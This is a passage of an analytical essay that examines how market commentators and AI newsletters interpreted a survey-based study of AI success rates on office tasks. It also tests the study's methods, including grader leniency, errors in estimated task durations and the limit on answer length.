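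In *Bubbles and crashes* (4 June 2026), Krainer wrote that AI increasingly looked like a bubble but warned against betting on a fall too early. He cited the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who lost $600 million in early 1999 on a $200 million bet against internet shares. Druckenmiller then bought $6 billion of technology shares almost exactly at the peak in 2000 and lost half of it in six weeks. Krainer recommends trend following, which means buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling, and his company sells a system for doing so.

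Neither recommendation depends on the study, because data centres need copper regardless of how good AI's answers are, and trend following doesn't require a view on their quality. Few other market commentators seem to have used the study. The investor news feed allmind.ai summarised Bove's *Fortune* article under the label "Market Impact: 0.2", presumably a low rating.

### "Minimally sufficient"

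Krainer's summary closely follows that article, which Tristan Bove wrote for Fortune (2026) on 3 April, and repeats its comparison of AI to a "disenchanted intern". According to the headline, AI is still just "minimally sufficient" most of the time, but most answers that met that standard exceeded it, and roughly nine in ten of all answers in the July data were at least useful after editing.

Bove also misread the study's measure of time. He wrote that AI's chance of a superior grade never exceeded 50% "regardless of how much time an AI model had". The study measured time by how long a person would need for a task, and did not vary how long the models could work. Krainer repeated the claim and added "or compute", which the study didn't test either.

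The researchers found that superior answers were a minority on tasks of every length. The April curve for superior work, which pools all 41 models, gives a rate of 31% for a ten-minute task and 22% for a 1,000-minute one.

Bove concluded from this that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job requires multiple steps, creativity or precision. But an employee whose work matched the average would miss a superior grade too. Graders saw no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows how often experienced workers would have reached that grade.

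### What unreliable work is worth

The sceptical case is stronger without these mistakes. Graders rated only about a quarter of answers superior, and the researchers expect near-perfect success to take years. A firm that can't tell which answers are unusable has to check them all, so the most it will pay for the AI is the value of the labour saved after checking.

Mistakes also accumulate over dependent steps, as in the argument for expecting crashing waves. Suppose that a firm has AI take a client's project through ten steps, from listing the requirements to writing the final proposal, and a single bad step ruins the result. If errors are independent and p is the success rate at each step, then:

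chance that all ten steps are right = p¹⁰

| Success rate at each step | All ten right, no checking | All ten right if a reviewer fixes nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | 70% |
| 80% | 11% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% |

The 80% and 95% rows are the two ends of the April projection for 2029. Even if that projection comes true, a firm that leaves a ten-step process entirely to AI could expect it to go wrong between 40% and 89% of the time. Firms would have to keep paying reviewers, which would limit what they could spend on AI.

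The last column shows how much a good reviewer can recover, though review adds cost. The results also depend on the assumption that errors are independent. If the AI misunderstands the client at the start and gets every later step wrong for the same reason, the errors are concentrated in a few projects instead of spread over many. In the extreme case, where the same fifth of projects fail at every step, an 80% success rate per step gives 80% overall instead of 11%.

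The survey results give a reason to doubt that errors multiply like this in ordinary office writing. If a 100-minute task were a chain of ten ten-minute tasks, the 68% success rate on each would imply a success rate of about 2% for the whole chain. The July curve puts the success rate on 100-minute tasks at 62%. This evidence covers only single written answers, because the models never had to pass work from one task to the next.

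Whole projects are a better test of that, and they give the sceptics better evidence. MIT FutureTech acknowledged in its April announcement that AI was still failing at 95% or more of remote freelance projects. It also named long-term planning and hallucination (presenting false information as fact) as continuing weaknesses. Krainer could have made a better argument from that passage than from the survey's grades.

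### Which forecasts the study contradicts

In the April issue, Krainer doesn't specify which hype AI might fail to live up to. Some well-known forecasts are specific enough to compare with the study, and the results vary by forecast.

The study conflicts most clearly with a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief, which Fortune reported in May 2026, that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. At the pace in the July version, a task on which frontier models succeeded 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 would have a success rate of about 86% by late 2027, so about one answer in seven would still not be usable as delivered. The prediction would come true only if AI improved much faster than the trend and firms adopted it almost immediately.

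The forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is harder to judge. He said in January 2025 that AI could be better than almost all humans at almost everything not long after 2027. The July version projects that 78–91% of frontier models' answers will be superior by 2030. Subtracting two years of gains, at about the yearly rate measured for minimally sufficient work, gives roughly 60–80% in 2028. If the trend holds, leading models will outperform the average worker on most of the survey's tasks at about the time Amodei had in mind.

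That would still fall short of the forecast, though by less than the comparison to a disenchanted intern suggests. The study can't measure the gap precisely because its highest grade, 9, only means better than an average worker. An answer slightly above average would get the same score as one that almost no human could match. "Almost everything" also includes much work that the survey left out.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. Mertens and colleagues write in the July version that the pace they document is slower than the scenario assumes. That is a fair description of 2024 and 2025. But the scenario's central claim is that progress will accelerate once AI does the research, and a projection at a constant pace can't test that claim.

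The scenario's milestones also concern programming and AI research, so METR's measurements are more relevant to them than grades for hotel rosters. The group behind the scenario shortened its forecasts in November 2026, so its members evidently don't think events have made its forecasts obsolete.

### The age of the tested models

Even the July version of the study includes no models newer than August 2025, so it describes AI as it was more than a year before the end of 2026. Krainer's April summary is in the present tense, although the newest models in the study were already eight months old by then.

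On the survey's own trend, success on three- to four-hour tasks would have risen from about 65% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 76% by the end of 2026. METR's results suggest a larger change in software work, where the 50% time horizon grew from a little over two hours for GPT-5 to as much as 27 hours for the best public models of November 2026. (The newer figure comes from a different and harder set of tasks, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough idea of the improvement.)

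These newer systems can also run programs, inspect the results and correct their own mistakes, which the survey's models had no way to do. A model with a spreadsheet could catch some of the errors that graders marked down by itself, such as a roster with no count of the hours. It is less obvious how much this helps with a leadership programme, and Mertens and colleagues have published no grades for newer models that would answer the question.

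"Minimally sufficient" was therefore an unflattering summary of mid-2025 models and is poor evidence about the products AI companies sell in December 2026. The sceptics' point about reliability holds up better, since someone would still have to check the work at a 76% success rate.

### From test scores to share prices

An investor needs another link in the argument, from the quality of AI's answers to the return on AI shares. Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect, so a company can do well and still disappoint them. A textbook formula for a company whose payouts grow at a steady rate shows how sensitive prices are to expectations:

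share price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − expected growth)

With a payout of $5, a required return of 10% and expected growth of 6%, a share is worth $125. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5%, it is worth $100. The share loses a fifth of its value even though the company is still growing and its products are as good as before. The survey doesn't measure the payouts or the growth that investors already expect.

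Something similar happened on 5 June 2026, when the Nasdaq fell 4.2% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 10.3%. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) attributes part of the fall to the chipmaker Broadcom, which reported very rapid growth in its AI business but didn't raise its longer-term outlook for AI revenue.

Better AI can also make shares fall. In February 2026, investors worried that language models would replace software companies' products. Fortune (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that this wiped about $2 trillion off software shares. Until recently, most people had assumed that higher productivity would be good for company valuations, as the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* explains, but they came to fear that AI would undermine many firms' business models. Analysts' short-term forecasts of US software earnings growth rose throughout the same month, according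 to MSCI's *Markets in Focus*, so the fear was about the longer term. An investor who believed Krainer's summary of the study might reasonably have bought software shares.

It also matters who keeps the gains, and competition can change that even if the AI's success rate stays the same. Suppose an AI-written report saves a customer $100 and costs the supplier $2 to produce. A supplier without competitors might charge $80 and make $78. If several companies offer equally good models, competition might push the price down to $3, leaving the supplier with $1 and the customer with $97.

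Capability does affect returns, because unreliable output limits what customers will pay, but so far this limit has been hard to see in sales. Frontier AI companies' revenue growth accelerated in 2025, when the models on sale were much like the best ones in the survey. Companies can increase revenue without making a profit, though, and the more developed sceptical arguments concern costs and prices.

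DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that AI companies could no longer afford the subsidies that inflated demand for their products, and that business customers became less keen once the subsidies shrank. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm argues that a planned $5 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030 won't pay off, because the cost of running the models is rising faster than revenue. The investment firm GMO (2026) accepts that AI has been advancing rapidly but still expects the bubble to deflate. It worries that investors are treating record earnings and a strong economy as if they were guaranteed to last.

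These arguments could be right even if every answer in the survey had scored 9. The study also came out late for anyone hoping to use it as a signal. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 April that Wall Street had already been quietly winding down its AI investments for most of a year.

### The report that 95% of AI pilots fail

In August 2025, a different MIT-branded publication helped to move markets. Fortune (2025) reported its finding that about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth while the vast majority stalled. The claim that 95% of pilots fail spread widely. According to Fortune (2025), that claim and a remark about bubbles by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, preceded a sell-off that cut $1 trillion from the value of the S&P 500.

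The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). They belonged to NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops infrastructure for AI agents, and had no connection with the rising-tide study. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. *Fortune*'s first article instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

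The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) explained what was wrong with the "95%" headline. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put a tool into use. The "95%" therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. Success meant a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and a project that broke even in that time counted as a failure.

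Wiblin thinks the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organisations interviewed. If it was three, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 2% to 16%. He also points out that all four authors were developing or selling the kind of agent technology that the report recommends as the solution.

Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, explains that investors also misread the cause of the failures. They took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, but it attributed the failures mainly to a "learning gap" in how organisations used the tools. Employees seem to have had less trouble. Fortune (2025) reported that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Kahn adds that the consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88%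 of pilots never reached production, but share prices didn't react then. Investors were probably responding more to the market's mood in August 2025 than to the finding.

The rising-tide study is much better evidence for what it measures than *The GenAI Divide* is. It draws on tens of thousands of grades, and its authors published their methods and prompts, whereas *The GenAI Divide* wasn't openly available when its 95% figure spread. Nobody appears to have linked the rising-tide study to a fall in share prices, but figures from both studies were misreported in similar ways. In 2025, a share of all organisations in *The GenAI Divide* was presented as a share of pilots. In 2026, the rising-tide study's success rate for frontier models on three- to four-hour tasks was presented as the share of all tasks that AI can do.

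The two also give investors different reasons for caution. Better models should improve returns if Krainer is right that the problem is the quality of AI's work. But if Challapally and colleagues are right that companies don't know how to use AI, models could keep improving for years with little effect on those companies' profits.

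## Import AI and a critic: how much work the findings cover

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the study as a sign that automation will spread widely, whereas market sceptics thought it showed that AI was weak. In the 6 April issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), he predicted a rising tide of automation "appearing in most places and continually getting better". *Rising Tides*, published in another newsletter, Thinking Aides, objected that Clark had extracted "the rosiest reading possible" and that the study doesn't support the words "most places".

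Import AI and the critic disagree about how much of people's work the survey describes. The paper's figures on how it selected tasks settle most of that dispute. The critic also doubts some of the measurements, and a few of those doubts are relevant to whether the curve is really flat.

### The two newsletters

Clark is Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit and leads the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of advanced AI. More than 100,000 people read Import AI every week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Anthropic built several of the models in the survey, so Clark has a commercial interest in evidence that AI is broadly capable.

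However, by "rosy" the critic means flattering to AI. For workers, Clark's reading is closer to a warning. He introduced the 2029 projection with "Don't let gradual fool you", and he found it hard to see how the economic status quo could last if AI kept improving. In September, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reported on an interview with Clark about AI's risks and what companies should do to reduce them.

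Clark also saw less conflict with METR than MIT FutureTech did. He described the study as a validation of METR's broad trends on the same day that MIT FutureTech said it "overturns" a prior view. His description is fair about the growth in task length, but it leaves out the difference in slope.

The critic drafted the post with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, after conversations with three other AI models. Claude suggested some of the main objections, including the one about tired graders. The critic had extracted the text it worked from by hand and left out most of the appendices, where the researchers report many of their checks. The objections still have to be judged on their merits, and the July version answers several of them.

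One of the critic's objections to Clark's phrase "most places" is that the paper says near-perfect performance may be years away. That statement is about reliability, so it doesn't contradict Clark's claim about breadth. AI could give usable answers 80% of the time in every occupation without being near-perfect in any. But Clark did leave the statement out, so his readers don't learn that work with little tolerance for errors may take much longer to automate.

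### How much of the work "most places" covers

GPT-4 judged that AI could save more than 10% of the time on 62.6% of O\*NET's task statements, so AI could indeed be useful in most places. But GPT-4's prompt gives scientific experiments as an example of work where AI would save 10–25% of the time, because it could help document the procedure. A similar study by Eloundou and colleagues, which Mertens and colleagues cite, required a saving of 50%.

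The researchers measured success only among the tasks that passed the screen. The table multiplies 62.6% by several success rates to estimate the share of all O\*NET tasks AI could complete, assuming AI fails every task the screen rejected.

| Success rate on tasks that passed the screen | Share of all O\*NET tasks |
|---|---|
| 60% (all models, July version) | 38% |
| 70% (frontier models, 1.5-hour tasks, late 2025) | 44% |
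| 80% | 50% |
| 88–97% (projection for 2030) | 55–61% |

By this measure, AI could not yet complete most tasks when the survey ended. It could complete half of them once its success rate on eligible tasks reached 80%, which the July trend implies for 90-minute tasks around the end of 2026. Clark's prediction was about the future, so it is compatible with these figures, but they are far below nearly all work.

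The calculation is rough because it counts each task statement once, whether millions of people do the task every day or a few hundred do it once a year. It also assumes that the 6,648 graded tasks resemble the 5,120 that passed the screen but have no grades yet. In April, Mertens and colleagues warned that occupations harder to survey may also be harder to automate, which would make the study's success rates too high. Their April sample had too few blue-collar jobs, and its median wage was $29 an hour, against $33 for the full set of occupations. Reassuringly, the average success rate stayed at 60% when the July version roughly doubled the number of tasks.

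But assuming a success rate of zero on rejected tasks is too pessimistic. The researchers selected tasks using GPT-4's rating of how much time a text-only language model could save. GPT-4 also rated the time a model could save with software tools, or with the ability to handle images and sound, but these ratings weren't used for selection. AI systems on sale in 2026 may therefore be able to do some of the rejected tasks.

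The critic is uneasy about a line in the screening prompt that told GPT-4 to consider technology likely to reach the market within 12 to 24 months. The critic concludes that part of the dataset reflects GPT-4's forecasts, but only the choice of tasks does. The grades are for answers that existing models wrote. If the line let in tasks that were still too hard for those models, it would have lowered the success rate. The line therefore doesn't undermine the flat curve or the level of success, though it may make 62.6% too high as an estimate of the share of tasks that AI could speed up at the time.

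The critic also lists areas where the tide is "harder to see", including blue-collar occupations and research in the humanities. For blue-collar work, this is true only of the physical part. AI did better than average on the written part, succeeding about 71% of the time in both construction and transport in April, although each figure is based on fewer than 250 grades.

The critic is wrong that the study deliberately excluded humanities research. The prompt for writing scenarios told GPT-5 to avoid academic demands "that would not normally be expected in day-to-day practice". Research is day-to-day practice for a historian, and O\*NET lists historians in a job family that the survey covers.

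### Work that doesn't fit into a written question

The screen removed most physical work. Its prompt lists surgery, hands-on equipment repair and physical therapy as examples of tasks on which a language model saves little or no time. The same category includes tasks that depend on being with someone in person or on knowledge that is hard to put into words.

Tasks could pass even if they involved files, software or other people. Only 232 tasks failed to yield enough valid scenarios, so GPT-5 nearly always produced a version of the task that a model could answer in writing, whatever the job involves in practice.

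A scenario can leave out part of the task it represents. In the one for "Train people in computer system use," a company is moving 25 employees to a new login and file-sharing system, and the model has to design a live training session of 60 to 90 minutes. The paper's example of a good answer is a timetable with instructions for each part. Someone still has to teach the session, notice who has fallen behind and help the visually impaired attendee mentioned in the scenario.

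Mertens and colleagues tried to prevent such substitutions. They told GPT-5 to discount a scenario heavily if it covered only the planning of a task that is mainly action. For example, if a home health aide's task is to help clients eat, writing a procedure for this should count as at most 10% of the task. Graders could also reject a scenario as unrepresentative. The training scenario got through anyway, perhaps because planning a session is part of a trainer's job.

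These steps also tend to remove tasks on which AI nearly always fails. The screen rejects tasks that a language model would barely help with, and the later checks replace any that can't be done in text. In April, most of the remaining tasks had success rates between 40% and 70%. A crashing wave starts with tasks whose success rates are near zero, so the survey may be missing many of the tasks it would hit next.

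The selection could also flatten the curve, because long pieces of work probably depend on files, software and other people more often than short ones. The next table shows what would happen if the survey had left out more work at longer durations and AI always failed at the omitted work. The shares in the third column are invented.

| Task duration | Success rate in the survey | Share of work left out | Success rate on all work |
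|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 10% | 61% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 35% | 40% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% | 60% | 22% |

The slope across all work would be about −0.86, three times as steep as the survey's and not far from the −1.08 the researchers estimated from METR's data. Nobody knows the real shares, because the graders estimated durations only for tasks in the survey.

The flat curve could still be right for written answers, but this possibility limits what we can rule out from it. If AI systems become reliable at operating office software within a year or two, many tasks that depend on that software could go from near-certain failure to frequent success at about the same time. Workers would experience that as a wave, but a survey of self-contained questions would not record it.

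### What the graders knew and how carefully they worked

The critic suspects that graders guessed the answers came from AI, since Prolific, which recruited them, advertises to AI developers. That is plausible because the survey began in September 2025, when chatbots were already familiar, and the graders saw five answers in a row with similar headings and lists.

It is less clear what difference this would make. Some graders might have been suspicious of AI and marked it down, while others might have been impressed that a machine could do the task. If suspicion lowered the log-odds of success by 0.3 on every task, for example, the success rate would drop by about seven percentage points on both ten-minute and 1,000-minute tasks. The measured success rates would then be too low, but the slope across task lengths would not change. The measured progress over time should also be unaffected, because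 graders who guessed that AI wrote the answers still didn't know which model wrote which.

Tired or careless graders could cause a different problem, because random marks flatten the curve. Long tasks didn't require much more reading, since every answer had the same 700-word limit. Mertens and colleagues also compared graders by their results on four attention checks, excluding anyone who failed more than one. The slope was −0.267 among those who passed all four and −0.272 among those who failed one. The level was also almost identical, at about 62% for a 100-minute task in both groups.

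The two groups did differ on how fast AI is improving. Across all models, the yearly gain in log-odds was 0.414 among graders who passed every check and 0.336 among those who failed one. The less attentive graders seem to have distinguished less between old and new models. They gave about 40% of the grades, so inattention has probably made progress look slightly slower than it was.

For the July version, the researchers discarded 43% of their data, up from about 35% in April. Discarding so much data can itself introduce bias. One rule removes graders who gave nearly the same mark to every answer, which would also remove a careful grader who thought the five answers were equally good. This could shift the level of success in either direction, but the similar slopes in the attention-check comparison suggest that it affects the slope of the curve less.

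The critic also suggests that graders were lenient on long tasks, and none of these checks rules that out. If graders gave the benefit of the doubt to plans they couldn't check, such as the leadership programme, the survey would overstate success on long tasks and make the curve too flat.

If the marks for ten-minute tasks are correct and the true slope is −1.08, a rough calculation puts AI's success rate on 1,000-minute tasks at only about 20%, whereas the survey's curve gives 55%. For leniency to explain the difference, graders would have to pass 44% of the answers that deserved to fail. That seems too many, given that the same people rejected almost half of the answers to tasks of this length.

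More modest leniency is more plausible. If graders wrongly passed one in five bad answers to 1,000-minute tasks, the true success rate would be about 44% and the true slope about −0.5, nearly twice as steep as the published slope but still less than half as steep as METR's. A good test would be to have specialists spend a few hours regrading each long answer.

### Errors in the durations

Graders estimated task times after reading the AI answers, so a short, fluent answer might have made a task look quicker than it is. The July version tests this. The slope is −0.270 with estimates given after reading the answers and −0.262 with estimates given before, so seeing the answers made almost no difference to the slope. But the comparison doesn't show whether either set of estimates is accurate.

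The critic doubts that they are, and considers a week much too long for designing the leadership programme. If graders overestimated all tasks by the same factor, the slope wouldn't change, but it would if they overestimated long tasks by a larger factor than short ones. If tasks that appear to differ tenfold in length really differed only fivefold, the true slope would be about −0.39, which is still shallow.

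Random errors are a greater threat, because they flatten the curve. When the errors are unrelated to the true durations, the effect is approximately:

estimated slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true durations and E is the variance of the errors, both on a logarithmic scale. For a true slope of −1.08 to look like −0.27, the fraction has to be a quarter, so E must be three times V.

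Mertens and colleagues simulated how large such errors would have to be. They started from METR's slope, added random errors to the durations of all 60,845 graded answers and re-estimated the slope, repeating this 1,000 times for each size of error. The slope fell to −0.27 only when the typical error was 5.5-fold. With errors of that size, half of all one-hour tasks would appear to take less than 11 minutes or more than five and a half hours. The researchers call such errors implausibly large.

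The simulation makes the flat curve look more robust to errors in the durations than it is, because it treats the recorded durations as correct and adds errors on top. If graders made such errors, the recorded durations already contain them, and the true durations vary less than the recorded ones. The error variance E then needs to be only three quarters of the recorded variance, rather than three times it as in the simulation. A quarter of the variance means a typical error half as large on the logarithmic scale, so the required error falls from 5.5-fold to the square root of 5.5, or about 2.3-fold.

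A typical error of 2.3-fold is much more plausible when one person estimates the time for an unfamiliar scenario, though it would still mean that error made up three quarters of the variation in recorded durations. With a typical error of about twofold, half of the variation would be error and the true slope would be about −0.54. Success would then fall from roughly 74% on ten-minute tasks to 50% on 1,000-minute tasks, a noticeably steeper decline than the published one but not steep enough to be a crashing wave.

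Timing people on a sample of the scenarios, as METR did for most of its tasks, would show how large the errors are. Having several graders estimate each duration would also help, because the differences between their estimates would give at least a lower limit on the errors.

### Answers of at most 700 words

The limit on answer length is another reason for doubt, although the critic doesn't raise it. It seems to have cut off few answers, since 84% of all answers were shorter than 600 words. GPT-5 was also told to write scenarios that someone could answer well in three pages or less. But the models were told about the limit and asked for shorter answers where possible, so they may have kept their answers brief.

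The computer training scenario asked for a session with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The paper criticises the bad answer for repeating the requirements as headings without content. That answer offers only placeholder links for the guide and the quiz. The good answer describes the session in much more detail, but it also includes neither the guide nor any quiz questions, and only tells the trainer to send out links. An employer who wanted the materials as well as the plan would have to ask again.

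The limit could affect both the level of success and the slope. Leaving out the quiz makes an answer less useful, so the limit may have lowered success rates, particularly on long tasks, where more is missing, in which case the true curve would be even flatter than the published one. But an outline also gives the grader fewer mistakes to find than the finished work, and this advantage is also greatest on long tasks. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by having graders score answers to the same long tasks written with and without the limit.
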